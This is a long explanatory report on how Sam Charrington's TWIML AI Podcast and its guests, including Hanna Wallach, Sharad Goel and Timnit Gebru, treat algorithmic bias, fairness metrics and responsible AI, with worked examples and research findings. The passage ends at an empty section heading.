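# AI fairness, bias and responsible AI on Sam Charrington's TWIML AI Podcast

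## The podcast and how Sam Charrington explains bias

The TWIML AI Podcast is an interview show about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns rules from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Sam Charrington, an engineer and industry analyst, launched it in May 2016 as This Week in Machine Learning & AI. Its recurring subjects include algorithmic bias and responsible AI. Algorithmic bias is a systematic pattern in the outputs of a model (the software that training produces) that disadvantages some people or groups, whether the cause is the data, the design or the use. Responsible AI refers to the principles, staff, processes and tools an organisation uses to try to prevent harm from its AI systems.

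### The show and its written record

Charrington began with a weekly news round-up, drawn from the hundred or so browser tabs he had open by the end of each week. The second episode already covered human bias in machine-learning models, according to the notes in TWIML's *The White House on AI, Aggressive Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Within a year he had moved to interviews because the news format took too long to prepare. TWIML, the company he built around the podcast, says its audience is researchers, data scientists, engineers and technically minded business and IT leaders. By March 2022 the show had about 600 episodes and more than 10 million downloads. It is still running, and StationLM's *Sam Charrington*, a podcast index page, lists episode 773 in August 2026.

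Charrington has two degrees in electrical engineering. He worked at AT&T when it was connecting businesses to the internet, then at start-ups in web software and cloud computing. Around 2012 he left to found CloudPulse Strategies, a research firm that advised companies on data and machine-learning tools. He has said it unnerves him when people call him a journalist.

The written record of what people said on the show is uneven. TWIML's *All Articles*, the index of the company's website, lists fourteen full transcripts, all of interviews with Microsoft staff. Three of these, with Hanna Wallach, Sarah Bird and Mira Lane, bear directly on fairness or responsible AI. Microsoft sponsored the series that includes the Wallach and Lane interviews, and Charrington thanks the company at the start of TWIML's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*. Most other episodes have only show notes,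 usually a paragraph or two of summary with some links. The best-documented conversations are therefore with employees of a sponsor, while the notes to interviews with outside critics give the topics but seldom the arguments. Charrington's own views are easier to trace because he wrote newsletters and essays and gave interviews on other podcasts.

### The 2018 account: all data has biases

Early in 2018 Charrington interviewed Moustapha Cissé, then a research scientist at Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris, for TWIML's *Security and Safety in AI* (2018), an episode published on 5 February. Cissé told him that you are what you eat, and "right now we're feeding our models junk food". Charrington reported the remark in a newsletter that month, TWIML's *The Importance of Diversity in AI*, and kept repeating the comparison for months.

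Sam Charrington explained bias when Jon Prial interviewed him for *The TWIML & AI CEO's Guide to Machine Learning and AI*, an episode of the investment firm Georgian's podcast. He said that all data has biases, which he meant as a neutral property of data, not a criticism of whoever collected it. He argued that training a model means finding the patterns in the data, and that those patterns are the biases on which the model bases its decisions. A company that does not know what biases its training data contains therefore cannot understand how its model behaves, and has no good reason to trust its recommendations.

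Georgian's podcast feed dates this episode 25 November 2019, which is too late. The conversation most likely took place in mid-2018. Charrington mentions in it that Cissé's move to head a new Google research centre in Ghana became public the week before. Prial also counts a little over 150 interviews, and the show's two-hundredth episode came out in November 2018.

The food comparison also led Charrington to a remedy. In TWIML's *Are Datasheets the answer to AI bias?*, which VentureBeat republished in May 2018 as *Datasheets could be the solution to biased AI*, he reasoned that people need to know what is in their training data to train a less biased model, just as they need to know what is in their food to eat better. He therefore welcomed a proposal by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues that datasets should come with datasheets, much as packaged food comes with a nutrition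 label. But a nutrition label helps because people broadly agree on what too much salt does to the body, whereas the same gap in a dataset can be harmless in one use and serious in another. A builder therefore needs to know what the model is for as well as what is in the data.

### Inherent and contextual risks

Charrington discussed the inherent bias in every AI model on The Reasoning Show's *A "AI & ML" Look Ahead for 2020*. He explained the idea most fully in March 2022, when Cindy Moehring, a former chief ethics officer at Walmart who now runs a business-ethics programme at the University of Arkansas, interviewed him for *Behind the Buzzwords in Tech with Sam Charrington*. He divided the dangers of AI into inherent risks, which come from how the technology works, and contextual risks, which come from how people use it and the environment in which they create it. These groups overlap.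 When Moehring asked him to repeat what he meant by inherent, he answered "how we make it", although he had already listed the environment in which people create AI as a source of contextual risk.

He explained inherent risk with a model that tells dogs from cats. A developer labels a collection of pictures "dog" or "cat" and runs them through a training algorithm, which produces software that can label new pictures. If every dog in the collection is outdoors on grass and every cat is indoors on a climbing frame, the model can label all the training pictures correctly by checking for green. A model that does this will label a cat on a lawn "dog". Grass and dogs go together in the collection because of where people took the pictures, and this spurious correlation breaks when the setting changes.

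His other case was a recruiting model. A firm trains a model on the CVs of everyone it has hired or rejected, then uses it to screen new applicants. Charrington told Moehring's listeners to pay attention to this one, which was a trick example, and then listed its attractions, which were less work for recruiters, fewer flights to interviews and even lower carbon emissions. But the firm's past screening may have favored applicants with traditional male names over those with female or ethnic names. If so, the model will learn that pattern and apply it to all future applicants. If it is a deep-learning model, the most powerful and most complex kind, the firm will also struggle to tell candidates why they were rejected, though Charrington added that researchers were working on that.

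He did not explain one difference between these similar cases. Testing the cat model on outdoor cats will reveal its mistake, but the usual test may find no mistakes in the recruiting model. That test checks whether the model reproduces some of the firm's old decisions that were held back from training. A model that marks down women's names will score well because the recruiters marked them down too.

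Charrington called bias an overloaded term and concluded that "we can never really eliminate bias, that's not the goal". In the broad sense he had used since 2018, bias is any pattern in the data that tilts a prediction, and a model needs such patterns to predict anything. A fraud detector, for example, works only because fraudulent card payments differ from honest ones. His worry was limited to biases that influence the prediction but that the builders do not understand, are not thinking about or are not looking for.

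This is right for the broad sense of the word, and it leaves a builder free to remove a particular harmful bias once somebody has found it. But examination alone does not settle much, because a firm could study its recruiting model, see that it favours men, and keep using it. The host of TDS's *(Practical) AI ethics* (2021), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, also assumes that nobody can remove bias from machine learning, but then asks which biases are acceptable and how extreme they may be. Charrington's formula is incomplete without that question. It also seems to conflict with TWIML's *Responsible AI*, a topic page on his own site that describes the challenge as making systems "free of the bias and inherent issues of humanity". The two agree only if "bias" on that page means unfair treatment and not pattern-finding in general.

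### Does knowing the data suffice?

In the recruiting case, understanding the data reveals the problem but does not fix it. Charrington described the model as a "candidate success predictor", but its training labels are "hired" and "rejected", so it predicts the recruiters' decisions. The labels do not record whether an applicant would have done the job well, and the firm cannot add that information for rejected applicants because they never worked there. Even if a team read every CV and counted the women's names in each pile, the model would still predict the wrong outcome. Someone would have to choose a different outcome to predict, or decide not to automate the screening.

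Charrington had gone beyond "know your data" two years before the Moehring interview, in an argument over a system called PULSE. Researchers at Duke University published the system, which turns a small, blurry picture into a sharp one, in June 2020. Earlier methods learned from pairs of low- and high-resolution images and enlarged the blurry picture step by step. PULSE instead searches the artificial images that a generative network can produce for one that matches the blurry picture when shrunk to the same size. Users soon found that it did badly on faces that were not white. It turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man, an example that also appears in AI Myths' *AI can be objective or unbiased*, a critique of common beliefs about machine bias. Robert Ness, who taught a course with TWIML, ran a photograph of Charrington through the system.

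Some researchers responded that algorithms have no inherent bias and that the engineers who use them should collect better data. In his essay on the affair, TWIML's *Bias in AI*, Charrington called this an abdication of responsibility. He argued that more diverse data could not be the only answer, because a designer could get less biased results from the same dataset, for example by adding constraints to the search or by giving these errors more weight in the loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training. A designer who leaves such measures out is also deciding, often without noticing, to accept worse accuracy for a minority in return for better accuracy overall. If 95 of 100 test faces are white, for example, a model can fail on all the others and still score 95 per cent.

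He then raised what he called a more fundamental question, whether even a less biased PULSE should exist and whom it might harm. The question matters because PULSE cannot determine the original face from a very blurry picture. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels, and PULSE returns one of them. Better-balanced data would change the sort of face it tends to invent, but the face would still be invented. A police officer who took it for a likeness of a suspect would be wrong with either version.

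The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *The Trouble with Bias* lists the training data, the model and the system's goals among the possible sources of bias. Knowledge of the data fully addresses only the first of these, so Charrington's 2018 rule is only a minimum. In the TWIML episode that accompanied his essay, *How External Auditing Is Changing the Facial Recognition Landscape with Deb Raji*, he said he did not fully see why it mattered so much to some people to separate biased algorithms from biased datasets. The distinction hardly matters to a person the system misjudges, but it matters to whoever has to repair the system, because adding more images will not fix a badly chosen objective.

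Charrington returned to emphasizing data when he spoke to Moehring's business audience in 2022. When she remarked that it all came down to what people feed into the model, he agreed that data was key. He said that contextual risks were part of the problem with the recruiting model, but he gave no separate example of them. He mentioned the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane only near the end, along with her warning against expecting technology to solve problems that technology did not create alone.

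### The June 2020 message and playlist

The PULSE dispute began within weeks of the murder of George Floyd by Minneapolis police on 25 May 2020. Around 1 June, Charrington addressed his listeners in a message that TWIML published as *On George Floyd, Empathy, and the Road Ahead*. He spoke as a Black man about his anger at the killing and at an incident in Central Park the same week, in which a white woman called the police on a Black man who had asked her to leash her dog. He said the protests were caused by centuries of racism that the United States had not come to terms with. He asked his audience to begin with empathy for the protesters, examine their own prejudices, and then speak up and support people working for change.

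He specifically asked people in AI to support organisations that try to ensure the fair and responsible use of AI, and organisations that open its development to a broad range of people. He listed AI Now, AI4ALL, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data for Black Lives and the Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence. He also included groups with no connection to technology, among them Black Lives Matter, Campaign Zero (which proposes policies to end police brutality), Know Your Rights Camp, the LGBTQ Freedom Fund and a collection of bail funds. He urged listeners to look for local groups too, which he thought were the most effective in their own areas.

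A week later, Charrington linked racism to the work of engineers in his introduction to *Ethics, Bias, and Fairness in AI*, a playlist of past TWIML episodes. He wrote that everyone has a duty to fight racism, but that people in machine learning have a "unique responsibility" to ensure that their products do not reinforce racial and socioeconomic biases. He did not explain there how a product could do this, but his recruiting example shows one way. Past discrimination becomes the training label, and the software repeats it on new people.

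The playlist has eight items, and its guests do not all propose the same remedy. Sharad Goel's episode is the most relevant to the occasion, since he started the Stanford Open Policing Project and uses machine learning to expose police behaviour. He also argues that mathematical definitions cannot settle whether an algorithm is biased. Wallach discusses how people's unintended biases enter machine learning. Sarah Bird and a panel from TWIML's conference discuss tools and working methods for companies. Ben Green questions what computer scientists mean by "good", and Birhane wants ethics to start from the communities that technology puts at risk. Karen Levy examines surveillance. Gebru surveys the field and the groups trying to diversify it. TWIML also invited listeners to a live viewing of an interview with Rumman Chowdhury, then head of AI responsibility at the consultancy Accenture.

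### Diversity in the field

Widening participation in AI was an old theme of Charrington's. In 2022 he told Moehring that part of TWIML's mission was to make the community of practitioners more diverse, but he did not argue for this goal. When they discussed teams, he used the word "interdisciplinary" to avoid overloading "diverse", and described a mix of data scientists, data engineers, machine-learning engineers, product managers and user-experience designers.

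Charrington argued for diversity of background in the February 2018 newsletter. He cited two McKinsey studies, of 366 and 1,000 public companies, which found that companies with more gender, ethnic and cultural diversity tended to be more profitable. He said he knew of no formal study linking the diversity of a data-science team to the performance of its models, but would expect a similar result. The McKinsey studies give little support for that, because they correlate diversity with profit across whole companies and do not measure errors in software.

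The newsletter also reports a more relevant reason from Cissé, who says companies should make their teams as diverse as possible "because only in this way will we notice the problems". PULSE fits this reasoning. Its failure became obvious once people tried it on faces that were not white, and a developer who was not white could have found it before the release by trying his or her own face. But this is one case, and "only" is too strong, because a careful tester of any background could have run the same check. Noticing a fault is also not enough to stop a release. Charrington told Moehring that people who object need the support of senior management to do that.

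## Where unfairness enters a system and what fairness measures can do

Hanna Wallach, a researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, appeared on the podcast on 20 February 2019. She had worked in machine learning for about 17 years, starting with methods for analysing large collections of text. She became more interested in the people who wrote the documents than in the documents, and moved into computational social science, which uses such methods to study society. About four years before the interview, she began to study how machine learning can disadvantage people.

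### Kinds of harm

Charrington expected many listeners to know ProPublica's investigation of software in the criminal courts, so he asked for less familiar examples. Wallach said she sorts cases by type of harm, following her work with Aaron Shapiro, Solon Barocas and Kate Crawford.

Some systems withhold opportunities. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring tool because it feared the tool would reinforce the imbalance between men and women. Other systems give some people worse service. Speech recognition software often used to misunderstand Wallach, who is British and has a lisp. In the talk *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice and Beyond*, Sharad Goel later reported that speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. He traced the gap to a lack of diversity in the training recordings.

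Wallach illustrated stereotyping with a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, which found that searches for names that sounded Black brought up advertisements hinting at criminality more often than searches for names that sounded white. For over- and under-representation, she cited Matthew Kay and colleagues at the University of Washington, who studied image searches for occupations. When men made up at least half of an occupation, the search results showed an even larger share of men.

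The type of harm affects what an auditor can measure. An auditor can compare the rates at which a hiring tool recommends men and women, or count a speech recogniser's mistakes for each group. Image search results don't directly deny anyone a job, so the auditor first has to choose a benchmark. Kay's team compared the pictures with the real workforce, but results that matched it exactly would still show mostly men in a mostly male occupation.

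### Decisions at each stage

Charrington suggested that unfairness always traces back to the data, as he believed at the time. Wallach agreed that much of it does, but she saw the main problem as "people's decisions at every point in that machine learning life cycle". She and Wortman Vaughan made the same case in their webinar *Machine Learning and Fairness*, which covers the stages from task definition to deployment.

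When developers define a task, Wallach wants them to ask who will gain power from the system and who will lose it. She said the answer sometimes shows that they should not build it. When Charrington asked for concrete examples, Wallach gave systems that rest on bad assumptions. She did not name one that a team should have refused to start, although she had earlier called Amazon's decision to drop its hiring tool "very sensible".

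One of her examples was predictive policing, which uses past arrests to forecast where crimes will happen. The developers assume that arrests in an area are a good measure of crime there. But arrests also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop, so a heavily policed poor neighbourhood will seem to have more crime than a lightly policed one with the same amount. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes how this can create a feedback loop. If the police send officers where the software predicts crime, those officers will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction.

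Boston's Street Bump app had a different problem, which came from how its data was collected. The app, which Wallach dated to 2011, used motion data from iPhones in moving cars to find potholes for the city to repair. iPhone owners at the time were mostly affluent and lived in certain neighbourhoods, so the app collected little data about roads elsewhere. The city noticed the problem fairly quickly. It could have filled the gap by surveying the streets the app had missed, whereas a police force cannot fix its forecasts by adding more arrest records of the same kind.

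Modelling adds further assumptions. Some school systems have judged teachers mainly by their pupils' test scores, although a good teacher does more than prepare pupils for tests. The choice of objective, the quantity that training tries to maximise or minimise, can also cause problems. Search engines typically optimise for clicks, among other things. Wallach said a search for "boy" often returned pictures of children while a search for "girl" returned pictures of grown women, probably because of what users clicked on, so the engine might have met its objective in both cases.

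When Charrington asked what a team could do beyond being mindful, Wallach recommended involving social scientists, lawyers, policymakers and the people a system will affect. She also advised teams to write down a model's assumptions and check that their data match the place where they will use the system. These steps take judgement, and she gave no evidence of how well they work.

### Putting parity into the objective

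Wallach also mentioned a mathematical remedy, and Charrington again asked for an example. She described a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "loan" and "no loan". Developers normally train it to reproduce the labels on past cases as accurately as possible. They can instead train it to do two things at once, by adding a parity metric, a number that compares how the model treats different groups. In its simplest form the new objective is:

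minimise error + λ × gap

Here the error is the share of wrong decisions, and the gap is the difference between the groups, for example in approval rates. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much extra error to accept for a smaller gap.

The following example is this report's, not Wallach's. Two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 60 people would repay, and in group B, 40 would. A perfect classifier approves exactly these people, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The table compares this classifier with three ways of closing the gap, assuming the lender always starts with the applicants most likely to repay.

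| Approved in A and B | Good applicants refused | Bad loans made | Error | Gap | Error + λ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 points | 0.20λ |
| 50 and 50 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 20 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 40 and 40 | 20 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |

Parity gives the lower total when 0.20λ is more than 0.10, which means λ is above 0.5. Each approval moved from group A to group B adds one point of error and removes two points of gap, so the best solution here keeps the whole gap when λ is below 0.5 and closes it completely when λ is above that.

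The last three rows have the same total but different consequences. Approving 60 in each group gives a loan to everyone who would repay, and the lender makes 20 bad loans. Approving 40 in each refuses 20 people who would have repaid. The formula counts every mistake equally, so someone has to choose between these outcomes on other grounds.

Wallach told TWIML that people often call these numbers fairness metrics, but they measure parity and leave out other parts of fairness, such as justice and due process. An approval gap of zero does not show whether the bank gave a refused applicant its reasons or a chance to appeal. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) draws on political philosophy to make a related criticism, that a single number makes it easy to compare people in public but leaves out differences in their social and political conditions. Two refusals count the same in the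 loan table even if one applicant has savings and the other has none.

Wallach still considered the method useful. She and her colleagues had published a version, with free code, that works with many kinds of classifier and many parity metrics. TWIML's episode notes list the paper as *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. A developer who uses the method must still choose the metric, and that choice can determine whether a classifier passes. The perfect classifier in the example fails a test of equal approval rates but passes any test of equal error rates, since it makes no errors in either group.

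### Do unequal rates show discrimination?

Sharad Goel, then at Stanford, came on the show in April 2020. According to TWIML's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness with Sharad Goel* (2020), he discussed police stops and his paper of the same name. The episode has only show notes, so the paper is the better record of his argument.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a difference in rates between groups does not by itself establish discrimination. They would first estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then set one threshold for everybody by weighing harms against benefits. For example, if preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining a defendant does harm, a judge should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing one. The share of people above the threshold will still usually differ between groups, because their risks differ. Discrimination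 concerns the standard applied to people near the threshold, while an approval or error rate averages over everyone on one side of it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer version that Goel co-wrote, replaced bail with less contentious examples, such as diabetes screening. If doctors test everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they will test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, because diabetes is more common in the first group. Doctors could test 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that this would harm people in both groups, because doctors would miss some Asian patients at relatively high risk and test some white patients who do not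 need it.

A similar point applies to the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. Its developers replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor generally cannot achieve both kinds of equality. ProPublica's finding therefore does not prove bias without further evidence.

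Equal default rates at each risk score do not prove fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and bases its risk scores only on postcode. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, a given score corresponds to the same risk for both races, and the bank passes a common statistical test of fairness. It can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants in high-risk areas by ignoring their income and credit history.

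The case for a single threshold is strongest in the diabetes example, where there are enough tests for everybody and each patient gains from an accurate decision. It is weaker when people compete for a scarce good. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a lender might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and that a college might value a diverse class. They want decision-makers to argue for such aims directly rather than rely on a parity formula to achieve them.

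Goel returned in August 2022 to discuss definitions of fairness based on cause and effect in TWIML's *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences with Sharad Goel* (2022). These definitions are meant to remove the influence of race on a decision, including indirect influence through schooling and test scores. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, one of them would require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of preparation.

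### When the records are wrong

The main reply to Goel is that the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased, as in Wallach's account of predictive policing. If the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same drug offences, a model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Like Charrington's recruiting model, it may still pass the usual test.

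To apply this assumption to the loan example, suppose 60 people in each group would repay, but the lender recorded 20 late payers in group B as defaulters and overlooked the same lateness in group A. The records again show 60 and 40. A model that approves 60 and 40 makes no errors according to the records, but it refuses 20 people in group B who would have repaid. A model that approves the right 60 people in each group is wrong 10% of the time by the same records. The apparent trade-off between accuracy and parity in this case comes entirely from the bad records.

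Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this label bias, calling it "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning", and know of no perfect solution. They suggest predicting outcomes that are harder to distort. For instance, the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime roughly matches what victims report, which is not true of drug arrests. They also consider loan default a good measure because it is the event the bank cares about. But a bank learns whether people repay only if it has lent to them.

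An unequal rate is therefore a reason to investigate how the outcomes were recorded. Goel's argument holds if the records are sound but is much weaker otherwise.

### What product teams told researchers

When Charrington asked whether academic research on fairness had drifted away from practice, Wallach said it had and described a study she had just finished. It began when she and her colleagues were designing an interface for their fair-classification method and learned from product teams that the tasks it handled were less common in industry than they had thought. The study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), drew on interviews with 35 people on 25 teams at 10 companies, followed by a survey of 267 practitioners.

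Much academic work dealt with yes-or-no decisions such as bail and hiring, but many interviewees worked on chatbots, web search or tutoring software, where a single approval rate or error rate captures little. One search team found that "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men and tried to change this, but many users thought it unethical for the company to manipulate the results. Few teams had any measure of fairness to track. Only about 70 respondents were asked about this, and 23% of them said it was very accurate that they had one.

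The second mismatch was over protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. Academic methods for checking a model usually assume that the developer knows these attributes for each person, but many teams did not. Companies that work with American schools are usually not allowed to collect them from pupils. One team working on automated hiring built a tool, the "SETHtimator", to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it buggy and decided against using it. Figures for a whole school or region help only a little, because a tutoring company, for example, may know a school's demographic make-up without knowing that only the gifted class uses its product.

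Practitioners also had more control over data than academics, who usually work with standard datasets. About 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over data collection. Among those whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data, the most common remedy. Collecting more data can be difficult. A team that scored essays automatically needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in its data, but did not know how to find more without paying people to score every essay. Sometimes changing the product was easier. When an image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, its developers replaced both labels with "healthcare professional".

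Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had attracted bad publicity. They warned that their participants may have been unusually motivated. Less motivated teams therefore probably face obstacles at least as large, but the percentages do not describe the industry as a whole.

### Protected attributes and the law

After Wallach described the missing attributes, Charrington said that in many cases where a company might want to use race or sex to make a model fairer, regulation forbids using it in any part of the decision. Wallach agreed and said she and a Stanford law student were writing a paper on the conflict.

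Leaving out a protected attribute such as race or sex can make decisions worse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a diabetes model without race underestimates Asian patients' risk, so a 1.5% risk threshold is in effect 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. COMPAS scores that don't account for sex overstate women's risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65% of men.

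Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that American courts examine government decisions based on race or sex with particular suspicion, but allow some of them. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved a risk tool that treated men and women separately. In employment and housing, the law can also forbid a practice that does not use race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job. So an employer may have to avoid using race in a decision but still need to know people's race to check the decision's effects.

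Charrington wondered whether something like differential privacy could give companies an acceptable way to use protected attributes. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to a calculation that the published result hardly changes whether or not any one person's data are included. Wallach instead described a proposal from researchers to encrypt the attributes so that auditors could use them while protecting people's privacy. She thought this was promising but difficult.

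Either technique could help a company measure its approval gap without exposing individuals. Charrington's original problem would remain, because a law against using race in a lending decision still applies when nobody can see the applicant's race. Product teams also told Holstein and colleagues that much of the difficulty would be convincing policymakers and others that the encryption was secure and worth the risk of a leak.

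### Whether the gaps have closed

Companies now test for fairness more often than they did when Wallach spoke. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which Wallach and Holstein co-authored, reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness or had done so only after a public complaint. In studies published after 2023, many had established procedures, and some teams now look for bias in their training data while still defining the problem.

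More than 120 of the studies report that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lack the necessary expertise. Some practitioners ran every metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used selected ones to justify the model. Goel and Wallach would probably expect this misuse, since calculating a metric doesn't show whether it suits the case.

Two smaller studies also suggest that the mismatch between metrics and products persists. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, who found definitions of fairness hard to apply and lacked suitable tools. They also struggled with the quality and diversity of their data, so control over collection had not solved that problem. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies. These systems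 have to serve sellers or creators as well as users, and giving neglected creators more exposure may give users recommendations they like less. Its interviews took place in 2022, so they are weaker evidence about the present. Neither study lists missing protected attributes among its main findings, so it is unclear whether that gap has narrowed.

Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers, has made the first mismatch harder to fix. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a fair output when a model can produce almost anything and it is unclear which groups the output affects.

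## Guests who question what gets built and who decides

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist whose datasheet proposal Charrington welcomed in 2018, gave the podcast three interviews between December 2017 and April 2022. In the first, she explained a prediction system she had built. By the third, she had left Google after a dispute over a paper. In that interview, she discussed whether ethics teams inside large companies could achieve much.

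### Estimating who lives in a neighbourhood from its cars

Charrington recorded the first interview, with Gebru, in Long Beach, California, at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Gebru was then a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft and an organiser of Black in AI, a group for Black researchers. According to the notes for the episode, *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate Demographics*, they focused on her recent paper with the same main title (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017).

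The US government spends about $250 million a year on the American Community Survey, whose figures for small areas can be years out of date. Gebru and colleagues wanted a cheaper and faster supplement. They collected 50 million Street View images from 200 cities. One program found 22 million vehicles in the images, about 8% of all vehicles in the country, and a neural network sorted them into 2,657 categories by make, model, body type and year. The researchers then counted the vehicles in each area and used counties whose names begin with A, B or C to fit equations linking the counts to census and voting figures. They tested the equations on the remaining counties.

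Across the 165 test cities, the estimates correlated with the survey at 0.82 for median income, 0.87 for the Asian share of the population and 0.81 for the Black share, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The correlation was only 0.54 for the share of people without a high-school diploma. A city also had an 88% chance of voting Democratic if a 15-minute drive through it passed more sedans than pickup trucks, and an 82% chance of voting Republican if the drive passed more pickups.

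Some of the local results are weaker than they look. In Gilbert, Arizona, the model classified 58 of 60 voting precincts correctly, but only two precincts there were Democratic, so guessing "Republican" every time would also have been right for 58. The method also doesn't require residents' consent. Gebru and colleagues wrote that public data should not compromise people's reasonable expectations of privacy, and called this a central concern for the future.

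According to the notes, Gebru also explained how fairness relates to domain adaptation, a family of techniques for making a model trained on one kind of data work on another kind for which the developer has few or no labels. Her research on recognizing cars shows why these techniques are needed. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild*, Gebru, Hoffman and Li (2017) trained a classifier on photographs from sales websites to distinguish 170 types of car. It was right 73.9% of the time on other sales photographs but only 8.5% of the time on Street View images, where cars are small, blurred and often half hidden.

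They addressed this by teaching the model each car's make and body type as well as its exact type. Street photographs of other Hondas and other sedans then help it recognise a Honda sedan for which it has no labelled street photographs. For car types without such labels, an existing adaptation method alone raised accuracy from 4.1% to 12.3%, and combining it with their approach raised accuracy to 19.1%.

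The notes do not include Gebru's explanation of the link to fairness, but these results suggest one. A model trained mostly on one group of people may fail on another, as the car classifier failed on the street, while still scoring well on its original test. Adaptation can reduce that kind of failure, but it cannot correct a label that was wrong from the start, such as an arrest record used as a proxy for a crime.

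### Gender Shades

Gebru had already measured a failure of this kind in commercial products. In April and May 2017, she and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab tested three programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test collections were little use for comparing skin types because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. So Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set for *Gender Shades* (2018), using the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

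| Company | Error, all faces | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The African photographs tended to be lower quality, which might have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were good and showed members of parliament with many skin types. Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women.

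These figures describe software from 2017. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' software in August 2018, after all of them had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This is good evidence that a public audit can push a company to fix a fault that the auditor can measure. But lower error rates don't settle whether anyone should be sorting faces by sex. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that the two labels leave out transgender people and that their study did not deal with consent or redress.

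### Bias that survives its removal

Gender Shades is on the resource list for Gebru's second interview, TWIML's *AI Rewind 2019* (2020). Gebru, by then a research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team, reviewed the year in fairness research with Charrington and discussed efforts by Black in AI, Women in ML and similar groups to diversify NeurIPS. She co-founded Black in AI partly to reduce the harm from racial bias in training data, according to WiDS's *Advocating for Diversity, Inclusion and Ethics in AI with Timnit Gebru* (2019), so she saw who works in the field and the quality of what it builds as one problem.

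The list also includes a paper on a failed repair. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far it leans towards "he" or "she":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

If g is this gender direction, scaled to length one, the repair in its simplest form subtracts the part of the word that lies along it:

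w′ = w − (w · g) g

The bias score of w′ is zero by construction, so "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". It is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" because the subtraction hardly changes the distances between those words.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and had a program sort the repaired versions into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original genders 92.5% of the time, against 99.9% before the repair and 50% for a random split. For a second repair method, which tries to confine gender to one number during training, the match was 85.6%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 repaired words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. It was right 89% of the time for the first method, which uses subtraction, and 97% for the second.

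They did not test a finished product, so the harm is an inference, but a reasonable one. A recruiting model like Charrington's could learn to prefer stereotypically male words in a CV without ever using "he" or "she". A team that reported only the official bias score would have seen a complete success.

### Datasheets and what they leave open

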